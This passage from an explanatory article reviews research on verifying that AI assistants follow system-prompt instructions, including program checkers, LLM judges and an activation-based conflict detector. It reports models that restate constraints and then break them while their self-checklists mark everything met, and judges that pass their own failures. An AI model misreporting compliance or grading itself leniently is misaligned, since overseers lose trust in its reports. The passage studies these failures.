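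The researchers chose topic and tone because they considered them the least subjective of the instructions that need a judge. Even so, judges' mistakes on them caused 12 of NSVIF's 18 false alarms. Another four occurred when NSVIF failed to produce a working program and the judge used in its place gave the wrong verdict. One came from an instruction that the model had invented during extraction.

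The other false alarm and all 23 missed violations occurred because NSVIF has the model copy the response into each program it writes, and GPT-4.1 sometimes altered the text while copying. In the 23 missed cases, the altered text followed instructions that the original violated. The company's software can easily prevent this error by passing the response directly to the program, as it does with `missing_documents`.

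### When the model is too weak for the method

NSVIF's accuracy depends on the model that runs it. It scored 93.2% with DeepSeek V3.1 and 94.8% with Qwen3-Max, while the simplest judge scored 71.2% and 71.6% with the same models. With GPT-4o, NSVIF scored only 82.0%, partly because GPT-4o misread some instructions. For example, it missed that a word limit excluded headings, so the resulting program counted the wrong lines. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model tested, scored 83.9% with NSVIF because it judged topic and tone too strictly, but it was the best simple judge, at 76.9%. Newer reasoning models may count more reliably and depend less on programs, but the study could not test this.

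GPT-4o-mini did worse with NSVIF than without it, scoring 37.3% compared with 66.6%. It extracted every instruction in 734 of the 820 cases, but in 508 cases it misclassified at least one, often by treating the topic as something a program could check. It then wrote programs that searched for a word such as "education" and rejected any text on the subject that lacked it. As a result, it rejected about three-quarters of the compliant texts.

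However, the drop in F1 exaggerates the harm. As a simple judge, GPT-4o-mini passed about 84% of the non-compliant texts, an error that hardly lowers F1. With NSVIF, its share of correct verdicts rose from 54.1% to 60.4%. Neither version would be much use to the rail company, since the simple judge would let most bad replies through and the NSVIF version would hold up most good ones.

Misclassification is also the easiest of these problems for a company to prevent, because a person can sort even eighty instructions in an afternoon. If it is unclear whether a program or a judge should check an instruction, a judge is safer, because a program with the wrong rule will make the same mistake on every reply the rule applies to.

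### Learning programs from labelled examples

Some requirements are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) have a model work out the rule from examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The result is one to six Python functions, and a response normally has to pass all of them.

A model first writes up to three candidate sets. The system runs each set on the labelled examples and picks the most promising one to improve. A second call to the model, acting as a critic, receives up to ten bad responses that the set passed and ten good ones that it rejected, and suggests what to change. A third call writes up to three revised sets. The cycle runs 20 times, and the system chooses which set $n$ to work on next by this score:

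$$F_1(n)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t(n)}}-\beta\,|V(n)|+\gamma\,g(n)$$

The square root term favours sets that the search has rarely tried to improve, where $t(n)$ is the number of attempts on this set and $T$ is the number on all sets. The third term penalises a set for its number of functions, $|V(n)|$. The last term adds a bonus if the set correctly classifies more than half of the good responses and more than half of the bad ones ($g(n)$ is then 1, otherwise 0). The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are tuned for each task.

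The instruction-following test used 300 responses by GPT-4.1 to tasks from IFBench, a benchmark of unusual but checkable instructions. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the functions:

| Model writing the functions | F1 before the search | F1 after the search | F1 on another model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4% | 81.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | 59.1% | 63.1% |
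| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41.1% | 51.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 42.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7% | 39.5% | 41.5% |

Some of these gains mean little. The published scores are consistent with a version of F1 that averages the F1 for good responses and the F1 for bad ones. GPT-4.1 followed its instructions in 34.7% of the responses, so a checker that accepted everything would score 25.7% on this measure, and one that rejected everything would score 39.5%. GPT-5.4 mini had exactly these scores before and after the search, so its functions probably went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything.

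Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions clearly worked better, and their score held up on responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But both models answered the same tasks, and the functions match the benchmark's own phrases, such as "between [number] and [number] words", so they would miss the same limit worded differently. The search fixed real faults, including one that let emoji count as words.

When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka let GPT-4.1 run the best functions on its drafts, the share of IFBench tasks it completed correctly rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. This gain probably overstates the benefit for new tasks, because the search had used labelled responses from the same benchmark.

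The rail company could try this on instruction 3 by labelling whether each of a few hundred replies promises a refund. The search might find phrases such as "you will have your money back" and "we will reimburse you". The resulting program would need little compute and be easy to read, but it would miss promises worded differently from the examples. It might also check for something that often accompanies a violation but isn't one. One function the system learned for coding tasks looks for words such as "probably" and "maybe", which may indicate faulty code but break no requirement. A person should therefore read the functions before the company uses them to block replies, and a judge would still have to check for promises in new wording.

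### Reading the model's internal activations

A checker can also examine the numbers that the model computes while processing a reply, rather than the reply's wording. In *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for cases where the user's message contradicts the system prompt. It looks for what they call response drift, where the model follows the user and breaks a system instruction.

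After the model has finished its response, the detector runs the whole conversation through the model once more and reads the final layer's output, a long list of numbers for each token. It joins the list for the last token to the average over all the tokens in the response. A small neural network turns this combined list, $v$, into two numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and then into a single score that the researchers call energy:

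$$E(v)=-\log\left(e^{f_1(v)}+e^{f_2(v)}\right)$$

Training pushes the energy of violating responses at least one point above that of compliant ones. For each pair, the network incurs a loss of

$$\max\left(0,\;1+E(v_{\text{compliant}})-E(v_{\text{violating}})\right)$$

which is zero once the gap is wide enough. In use, the detector flags any response whose energy exceeds a threshold.

Ma and colleagues tested the detector on five open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They set its threshold to catch 95% of violations and measured the false-alarm rate, which is the share of compliant responses it flagged. This rate ranged from 2.7% for Mistral 7B to 35.1% for Phi-3 Mini on types of conflict included in training, and from 10.3% for Qwen2.5 14B to 45.0% for Phi-3 Mini on types absent from training. Existing detectors, most of which look for signs of attack in the prompt, usually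 had false-alarm rates above 70%.

Even the better rates would be awkward in customer service. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies break an instruction and the detector performs as it did for Mistral 7B on unfamiliar conflicts, with a false-alarm rate of 16.6%. It would catch about 48 of the 50 but also hold up about 158 of the 950 replies that followed the instruction.

The test may also have been easier than real use. In the training data, the normal examples have an empty user message, while the conflict examples contain a contrary instruction. Since the model's internal numbers reflect the whole conversation, the detector could do fairly well by detecting the contrary instruction, whether or not the response obeyed it. The tests on unfamiliar conflicts make it less likely that this fully explains the detector's performance, but they don't rule it out.

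The detector's main drawback for checking a system prompt one instruction at a time is that it gives one score for the whole response and doesn't identify the broken instruction. The bank details missing from the refund reply don't count as response drift, because the customer never asked the assistant to leave them out.

The training labels came from programs that checked requirements such as language, length and JSON format, so the company could just run those programs for such instructions. The detector would be more useful for courtesy or implied promises, which Ma and colleagues did not test. The detector also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that use a model through a provider's interface generally don't have. A company that runs its own model could use the detector as an extra alarm for replies to customers who argue with the rules, and still rely on a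 program or a judge to identify which instruction the reply broke.

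## How accurate the verdicts are, including a model's verdicts on itself

To find out how often a judge is wrong, a company has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who read the same replies. The benchmark behind NSVIF is little help because its researchers built the violations around rules that a program can check. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested judges on instructions about content, style and faithfulness to a source, as well as counts and formats, and had people label every instruction separately.

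### How people labelled the responses

Lee and colleagues took 141 tasks, containing 653 instructions in total, from ComplexBench and an older benchmark, InFoBench. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, write one response to each task. They chose a small model because stronger ones follow nearly every instruction, which would leave the judges few violations to find.

Human annotators then labelled each instruction "yes" (followed), "no" (broken or ignored) or "partial". One task is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response reads "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It gets a yes for the number of sentences, a yes for grammar and a no for avoiding the letter.

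The annotators gave 555 yes labels, 65 no labels and 33 partial labels. Three of them independently labelled the same 10% of the tasks, about 14, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is high, but those tasks probably contain only three or four partial labels, so the human labels for partly followed instructions may be less reliable than the kappa suggests.

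Each judge received the task, the response and all the instructions in one call, and returned a label for each instruction. This is joint checking because the judge can see the other instructions and its earlier labels, even though the prompt tells it to consider each instruction independently. Each task is a single request with no system prompt or earlier conversation, so a judge may do worse when it has to read a long exchange with a customer.

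### Why 86% accuracy means so little

Accuracy is the share of the 653 instructions on which the judge's label matches the human one. Since 85% of the human labels are yes, a program that always answered yes would score 85.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, scored 85.8%, which is about five more correct labels. Only three of the eleven judge runs scored higher than the program would.

Macro-F1 gives the rarer labels more weight. It calculates F1, the same mix of precision and recall as in the NSVIF study, for each label separately and takes the average:

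$$\text{macro-}F_1=\frac{F_1(\text{yes})+F_1(\text{partial})+F_1(\text{no})}{3}$$

A program that always answers yes gets 91.9% for "yes" and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 30.6%.

The researchers also measured how often labels change when they shouldn't. They ran each judge five times on the same input, at a setting that makes its output more random, and counted the instructions whose label varied. They then turned the randomness down and changed the layout of the judge's prompt, for instance by reversing the list. Finally, they reworded or rearranged the response in ways that left every human label unchanged.

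| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Labels that varied over five runs | Labels that changed with the prompt layout | Labels that changed with the response's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (calculated) | – | 85.0% | 30.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 85.8% | 59.8% | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 82.1% | 60.7% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 82.8% | 63.7% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
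| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 82.2% | 58.5% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 84.8% | 60.3% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 77.5% | 59.2% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 80.9% | 61.6% | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 85.5% | 51.8% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 83.6% | 56.9% | 14.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 85.3% | 52.9% | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

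Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the best macro-F1, although its accuracy is two points below that of the program that always answers "yes". A judge can be useful even if it is less accurate than that program. Suppose a judge correctly labels 80 of the 98 instructions that the responses didn't fully follow, and wrongly flags 90 of the 555 that they did. Its accuracy is 83.5%, while always answering "yes" would score 85.0% but miss all 98 violations.

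Macro-F1 also has a weakness, which is that the 33 partial labels count for a third of the score, as much as the 555 yes labels. A company that holds back every reply with a partly followed instruction would treat "partial" and "no" verdicts the same way, so macro-F1 somewhat understates how well judges would work for that company.

It matters when a judge labels a partly followed instruction "yes", and most of the judges chose that label for such instructions more often than "partial". A judge could make the same mistake with the refund reply, which lists four of the five documents, unless its question specifies that four is a fail.

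### How stable the verdicts are

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but it often made the labels less stable. The share of labels that varied over five runs rose from 2.9% to 14.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and roughly doubled for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how a judge settles borderline cases, which corrects some labels and makes others vary from run to run.

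When a new prompt layout turned a right label wrong or a wrong one right, usually between 40% and 60% of those changes were for the worse. The main exception was GPT-5.2 without reasoning, at 64%. The company therefore can't tell from a changed verdict which version is right, but a person may want to look at the case. For several of the commercial judges, verdicts on instructions to stay faithful to a given text were among the least stable when the layout or wording changed.

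For most judges, labels varied more over repeated runs in tasks with only two instructions than in tasks with more. Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest that a longer list breaks the task into more specific questions, which leaves less room for doubt in each. But the hard tasks also have more instructions than the easy ones, averaging 6.5 against 2.7, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of list length.

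These rates are also per instruction, but a company acts on the verdicts for the whole list. Any two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning disagreed on 2.5% of the labels. If there are eight instructions and the disagreements are independent, two runs would disagree on at least one label in about 18% of replies. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whose runs disagreed on 7.4% of labels, the figure would be about 46%. Turning down the judge's randomness should reduce these disagreements, but small changes to the prompt or reply would still flip some verdicts.

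### Can a model check its own response?

Qwen3.5-4B ranked near the top on accuracy, but Lee and colleagues point out that it belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the responses. It may therefore have been biased toward approving them. This risk would be greater if the rail company had the assistant check its own replies.

There is a decent case for having the assistant check its own reply. It already has the system prompt and the conversation, including the customer's question and any booking look-up result, so nobody has to decide what to pass on to a separate judge. Checking can also be easier than writing. The assistant had to satisfy seven instructions at once to write the refund reply, but to check instruction 4 it only has to compare five documents with the finished text. If it left out the bank details by oversight, it has a fair chance of noticing.

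Some violations, however, are misjudgments rather than lapses. If the assistant takes "You will have your money back within ten working days" as information about the process, it will probably read the sentence the same way when it checks its response. Mu and colleagues found that their model improved its own responses on one set of tests and made them worse on another, which could reflect either lapses or misjudgments.

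#### A checklist inside the prompt

*Structured Outputs in Prompt Engineering* (Ye, Bai and colleagues, WASP workshop, 2025) puts the self-check into the prompt. The model breaks the task into parts, lists each requirement, writes the response, and then marks each requirement Y or N. The paper tests this on Inverse IFEval, a set of tasks that go against models' habits, such as giving a wrong answer on purpose or writing code without comments. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each answer with a reference.

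All five models did better than with the bare task, by 1.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.2 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 6.1 for Qwen 3 32B, 7.6 for o3 Pro and 20.7 for DeepSeek V3.1. The mean gain is 8.05 points, or 4.9 without DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues report an average of 10.06, which is the sum of the five gains divided by four instead of five.

The self-check probably had little to do with these gains. The model does it after writing the response, and the prompt doesn't ask for revisions, so an N doesn't change the text. Listing the requirements before writing seems the more likely cause. Ye and colleagues didn't test the prompt without the self-check or measure whether the Ys and Ns were right.

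In the same study, ranking the requirements as critical, important or secondary lowered the score from 77.1% to 68.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 80.0% to 67.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages fit samples of 48 and 40 tasks, so the drops would be four and five tasks, too few to justify a company giving up on ranking its instructions.

#### Models that restate a rule and break it

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) studied what models report about their own compliance. He gave seven models research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources or a minimum sample. Over six turns, a scripted user pressed for changes such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, he asked the model in a separate call to restate the constraints, and kept its answer out of the conversation.

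The models restated the brief with 97.3% accuracy, but many still departed from it. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly and then broke them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Forgetting can't explain this, because the brief was still in the conversation and the models could restate it when asked. Reminding the models of the brief after the second and fourth turns helped some and barely affected others.

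Opus 4.6 graded 91% of these failing runs as stretching a constraint rather than breaking one outright. This partly explains why the two judges' figures are so far apart, since most runs were borderline between full compliance and a small departure.

The models also had to include a checklist of the constraints in their final proposal. In the runs by five commercial models, the judge found 282 departures from a constraint. The models' checklists mentioned the constraint in up to 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223, and never flagged it as a problem. They also didn't flag any of the 4,052 constraints that the proposals had kept. Readers can't use a checklist that never flags a problem to tell which constraints were broken. If the rail assistant ended each draft with a note that it had followed all eight instructions, the company could ignore the note.

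The 282 departures rest on a language model's verdicts, which may be wrong, but this judge seems to err towards leniency. When people and the judge rated the same 486 constraints, people found 61 stretched or broken and the judge found 26. Kruthof's figures include another misleading agreement rate. Programs that checked some of the constraints agreed with the judge 96.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16, presumably because nearly all the verdicts on both sides were "kept".

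A better-designed self-check might be more accurate than these checklists. The models wrote each checklist in the same message as the proposal they had just defended, and each checklist covered all the constraints at once. A company would more likely run the check in a new call, giving the model the finished reply and a single question.

#### How lenient models are towards their own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested nearly that arrangement. Twelve models answered the tasks in IFEval, then judged their own and each other's responses one instruction at a time. Programs supplied the correct verdicts. The judges were right on 81% to 91% of the instructions. For each judge $J$, the researchers compared its missed-violation rate $M$ on its own responses with its average rate on responses by models from other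 families:

$$\text{self-preference ratio}=\frac{M(J,J)}{\text{average of }M(J,G)\text{ over unrelated models }G}$$

A ratio above 1 means the judge passes its own violations more often than other models'. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30). GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but the uncertainty range is wide (0.48 to 2.53) because it broke few instructions. So for rules as explicit as IFEval's, a model is at most slightly more lenient when judging its own responses.

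The effect was much larger for some judges on code, where they judged whether a program would pass a given test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as unrelated models' failures. Difficulty explains some of this effect, but not most of it, as a strong programmer's remaining bugs tend to be hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and to zero in the easiest.

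*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for studies in which a judge chooses between two answers. It compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer to the same question by a model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. Using a different model as the judge will help the rail company if its assistant is too lenient on its own writing, but a different model may well miss the violation too if the case is hard.

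Self-checking looks least reliable for instructions about courtesy. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after Pombal and colleagues adjusted for its general leniency. The gap was among the largest for criteria about communication and among the smallest for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to check. The judges were also language models, so these figures are less reliable than those for IFEval.

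Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't stop judges from favoring their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical test, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this bias slightly, by about 8%.

### Does a different model make different mistakes?

A second model removes the self-preference, but it helps with hard cases only if it gets right what the first one gets wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often that happens with two quite different kinds of judge. They used Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, and three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Jev's price is a small fraction of a language model's. All four judged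 the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts, which people had already rated.

From each of seven sets of texts rated on a scale, Rao and Callison-Burch picked Jev's 12 most confident errors, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that chance would produce 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human rating. The result barely changed when the language models read all the criteria at once, reasoned for longer or were replaced with more expensive models from the same companies.

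The language models repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, compared with the 47.9% expected by chance. The exception was a set of learners' essays, where they repeated its errors no more often than chance predicts. They still got every one of those cases wrong, usually by placing the essay even lower than Decider did.

#### When the human label is the problem

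Errors in this study are disagreements with human ratings, and some of those ratings are doubtful. In six of the seven sets, several people rated each text. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors in those sets, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed among themselves.

This inflates the count. Suppose one person gives an essay's grammar 3 out of 5 and another gives it 4. The study rounds the average of 3.5 up to 4. If Jev and the three language models all answer 3, the study records one error and three repetitions, even though one of the two people agrees with them. In the set of learners' essays, 46.8% of the ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels.

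The people also had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read rewritten criteria. If those instructions included a convention that the criteria left out, all the judges would miss it. The chance figure of 50.3% doesn't correct for either problem. It allows for a judge's general habits on a criterion, such as marking low, but not for particular cases being ambiguous or mislabelled.

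Disputed labels can't explain all 72 cases, because the raters agreed unanimously in ten of them. In those ten, the judges probably did share a mistake, possibly because they share training material. For instance, the code used to train the Decider takes some of its labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is related to one of the three language models. Jev's makers haven't disclosed its training data.

The 96.0% also comes from the cases where agreement was most likely. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer more often than expected, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and by 9 on the essays. Most of the criteria also asked for a level on a scale, not whether a reply followed an instruction. On HealthBench, whose yes-or-no criteria are closer to the rail company's list, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared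 with 24.8% expected, so they got more than half of those cases right.

The difference between these rates matters to a company that adds a second judge. If each judge misses 20% of violations and their misses are independent, 4% of violations will get past both. If the second judge repeats 44% of the first one's misses, about 9% will get past both, still a useful improvement. If it repeats 96%, 19% will get past both, and the second judge is hardly worth paying for.

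The rail company can measure for itself how often two judges miss the same violation before it chooses a pair. It needs a few dozen replies that break each instruction, with labels that at least two people agree on. It can then run both judges on all of the replies and count the violations that both miss for each instruction. For refund promises, the replies should include some that the assistant wrote, because made-up violations tend to be more blatant than real ones.

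## Judging instructions separately or together

A company that has chosen its judges still has to decide how many instructions each call covers. One call could return all the verdicts on the refund reply, or each instruction could have a call of its own. The case for separate calls is usually some version of this argument:

1. The verdict on one instruction should not depend on which other instructions the judge has to rule on.
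2. When a judge rules on several instructions in one call, its verdicts do depend on the others.
3. Therefore, separate checking gives more accurate verdicts.

These premises don't sufficiently support the conclusion, because a verdict that changes when the list changes may have changed from wrong to right.

### When the other instructions matter

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) turns the first premise into a formal condition:

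$$\mathcal{M}(c,R)[r]=\mathcal{M}(c,R')[r]\quad\text{for all lists } R,R' \text{ that contain } r$$

Here $c$ is the conversation, including the response, and $r$ is one instruction. $\mathcal{M}(c,R)[r]$ is the judge's verdict on $r$ when it judges every instruction in the list $R$. One of the lists may contain only $r$, so the condition also requires separate and joint checks to agree. The researchers call a failure of this condition rubric interference.

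The rail company's word limit shows that the condition can be too strict. Suppose the assistant answers a refund question in 140 words. A judge that receives only "Use at most 120 words" will fail the reply. But the right verdict also depends on whether the customer requested a timetable and on instruction 4, whose list of documents takes precedence over the word limit.

A bare list of five documents takes about 15 words, so the rest of the reply is still too long at 125 words. If the assistant also explained where to find each document, the list might take 40 words, leaving 100 for the rest, and the extra length would be justified. A judge could work this out if it saw both instructions, but not from the word limit alone.

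So the first premise is false for the raw lines of a system prompt. It becomes reasonable once each item on the list includes whatever else bears on it. For the word limit, the item could read:

> Is the reply at most 120 words long, not counting words that list or explain the documents for a refund claim? Answer "Not applicable" if the customer requested a full timetable.

With this wording, it shouldn't matter whether the judge also judges courtesy. The definition of a promise in the judge's prompt similarly helps with the ban on promising refunds.

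A check of a single instruction should include that instruction with its condition, exceptions and definitions, along with any instruction that overrides it. It also needs the customer's messages, the whole reply and, for instructions about actions, the log of what the assistant did. It doesn't need the verdicts on the other instructions. A company worried about leaving something out can include the entire system prompt as background and still ask for only one verdict.

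### How one verdict affects another

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. In a joint check, the judge usually writes an analysis and a verdict for the first instruction, then for the second, and so on. Leaving out the analyses, the probability of a set of verdicts is

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n\mid c,R)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(v_i\mid c,R,v_1,\dots,v_{i-1})$$

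In a separate check, the probability of each verdict is $P(v_i\mid c,r_i)$. In a joint check, the rest of the list and the verdicts already written may also influence a verdict. If a judge has just written that the refund reply makes a forbidden promise, it may become more likely to write something critical about the documents too.

The interference study gives an example in which two scores moved in opposite directions. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, scored an answer to a question about business ethics. It gave 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged each criterion alone, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it judged them together.

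The researchers also measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each part of the earlier text as it writes. In ten samples, about 17% of the attention went to the first analysis while the model wrote the second. This fits the explanation, but attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage changed the verdict.

To measure interference, the researchers compared verdicts on the same criterion when it appeared in different lists. They compared the criterion alone with the full list, a shorter list with a longer one, one order with another, and a relevant list with one padded with criteria from unrelated conversations. The judges were Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

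On HealthBench's medical conversations, where every verdict is yes or no, 11.3% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed between checking the criteria separately and checking them together. Reordering the criteria changed 10.0% of verdicts, and adding unrelated criteria changed 10.8%. All the verdicts stayed the same in only 36% of the test conversations, or about 18 of 50.

Longer lists changed only slightly more verdicts. With two criteria per call, 10.5% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed from those it gave when judging each criterion alone, and with eight the share was 11.6%. So judging the rail company's instructions in pairs would probably remove little of the interference. List length mattered more on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions where the judge scores each criterion on a scale. The share of scores that changed there rose from 16.3% with two criteria to 24.0% with eight.

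Random variation doesn't explain these changes, because repeated runs agreed on at least 98% of verdicts. But the four tests did not include a harmless change to the separate prompt, such as a new layout. Lee and colleagues found that layout changes alone altered between 3% and 9% of their judges' labels. Some of the 11.3% may therefore come from a general sensitivity to prompt changes, which would also affect separate checks.

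### From changed verdicts to wrong ones

The second premise holds up well, at least for these four models. Whether interference makes verdicts less accurate is a different question. Let $b$ be the share of verdicts that joint checking changes from wrong to right, and $h$ the share that it changes from right to wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts:

$$\text{joint accuracy}-\text{separate accuracy}=b-h$$

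A consistency test measures only $b+h$. Finding the difference between $b$ and $h$ requires comparing both sets of verdicts with a reference, as the interference study did on HealthBench with GPT-4.1. The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming they all cover the same verdicts.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Separate verdicts matching GPT-4.1 | Joint verdicts matching GPT-4.1 | Changes that moved towards GPT-4.1 |
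|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 72.9% | 77.3% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.6% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.3% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 43% |

The two smallest judges showed the most interference, yet they matched GPT-4.1 more often when they judged everything together. The researchers acknowledge that the other criteria may have given them useful context. The two larger judges did slightly better with separate checks, but the test set holds at most 500 verdicts, so the difference of 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-14B is about three verdicts. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, and a judge that agrees with it may share them.

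#### Training a judge to ignore the rest of the list

The same researchers devised a remedy that keeps joint checking but trains the judge to reach the verdicts it would have given separately. The judge first writes a joint evaluation. A slowly updated copy of the judge then reads each analysis with only that one criterion in its prompt and computes how likely each token would have been. Training minimises

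$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}D(p_t,\hat q_t)+0.4\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}D(p_t,q_t)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. $A$ contains the tokens in the analyses, and the first term pulls the judge's joint probabilities, $p_t$, towards the copy's separate ones, $\hat q_t$. $S$ contains the verdicts and formatting, and the second term keeps them close to what the copy would write with the full list, $q_t$. Without the second term, the judge soon stopped producing a usable format. The training also shuffles the lists and sometimes adds unrelated criteria.

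On ResearchQA, the share of responses that Qwen3-8B scored identically in separate and joint judging rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench it rose from 22% to 34%, and for Qwen3-32B it stayed at 36%. The trained judges also wrote longer analyses, about 50% longer for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, which reduces the savings from joint checking.

The training treats the separate verdict as correct, so it can reinforce the judge's mistakes. Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts became more consistent after training, but their agreement with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement rose from 72.6% to 75.5%. A company would need access to the judge's weights to train it, and labelled replies to find out whether the training had made it more accurate.

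### Comparing both methods with human labels

The best evidence that separate checking is more accurate comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 requirements with human labels. About two-thirds concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern coding agents, where the judge reads a record of everything the agent did, averaging 49,400 tokens. Many of the coding requirements come from system prompts, project rules and tool descriptions, so they are closer to a deployer's instructions than the requirements in most benchmarks are.

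Two groups of annotators labelled every requirement independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest. The researchers score judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge passes and the share of unmet ones that it fails, so a judge that always answers yes scores 50%.

When given one requirement per call, the best judges did about as well as the individual groups of annotators. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7%, while the annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On coding, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%, while the annotators averaged 90.5%.

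Peng and colleagues then gave six judges several requirements per call. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the judges.

| Judge | Reports: 2 per call | Reports: 3 | Reports: 4 | Coding: 2 per call | Coding: 3 | Coding: 4 | Coding: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
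| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |

On research reports, judging requirements together mostly caused small losses in accuracy, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better that way. On coding, all six judges lost accuracy with four or five requirements per call. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the amount of evidence, since the judge has to find several things in one long record of edits, failures and repairs.

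The size of the coding losses is less certain than their direction. This test used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding requirements, of which perhaps 30 were unmet. The score averages over four categories, so one verdict in a small category can move the total by several points.

Formatting may also account for part of the loss. When software could not read a judge's answer, the researchers assigned a verdict at random, and one badly formatted joint answer can affect several verdicts. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8% on the full coding set. A loss of 35.4 points from about that level would leave it at 45%, which is worse than guessing, and divided attention alone would be unlikely to cause that.

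The coding test suggests that a separate check can include the whole system prompt. The agent's record contains its messages and the rules it worked under, so a judge given one requirement per call could still see the other instructions without having to rule on them.

The rail company's replies are much shorter than the research reports, so judging the instructions together might reduce accuracy only slightly on an ordinary refund question. The coding results are more relevant if the judge has to search a long conversation with many look-ups.

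#### Repeating a check

A company could also use extra calls to repeat the same check and take a majority vote. If a judge is right about a particular instruction with probability $p$ on each run, a majority of $k$ votes, where $k$ is odd, is right with probability

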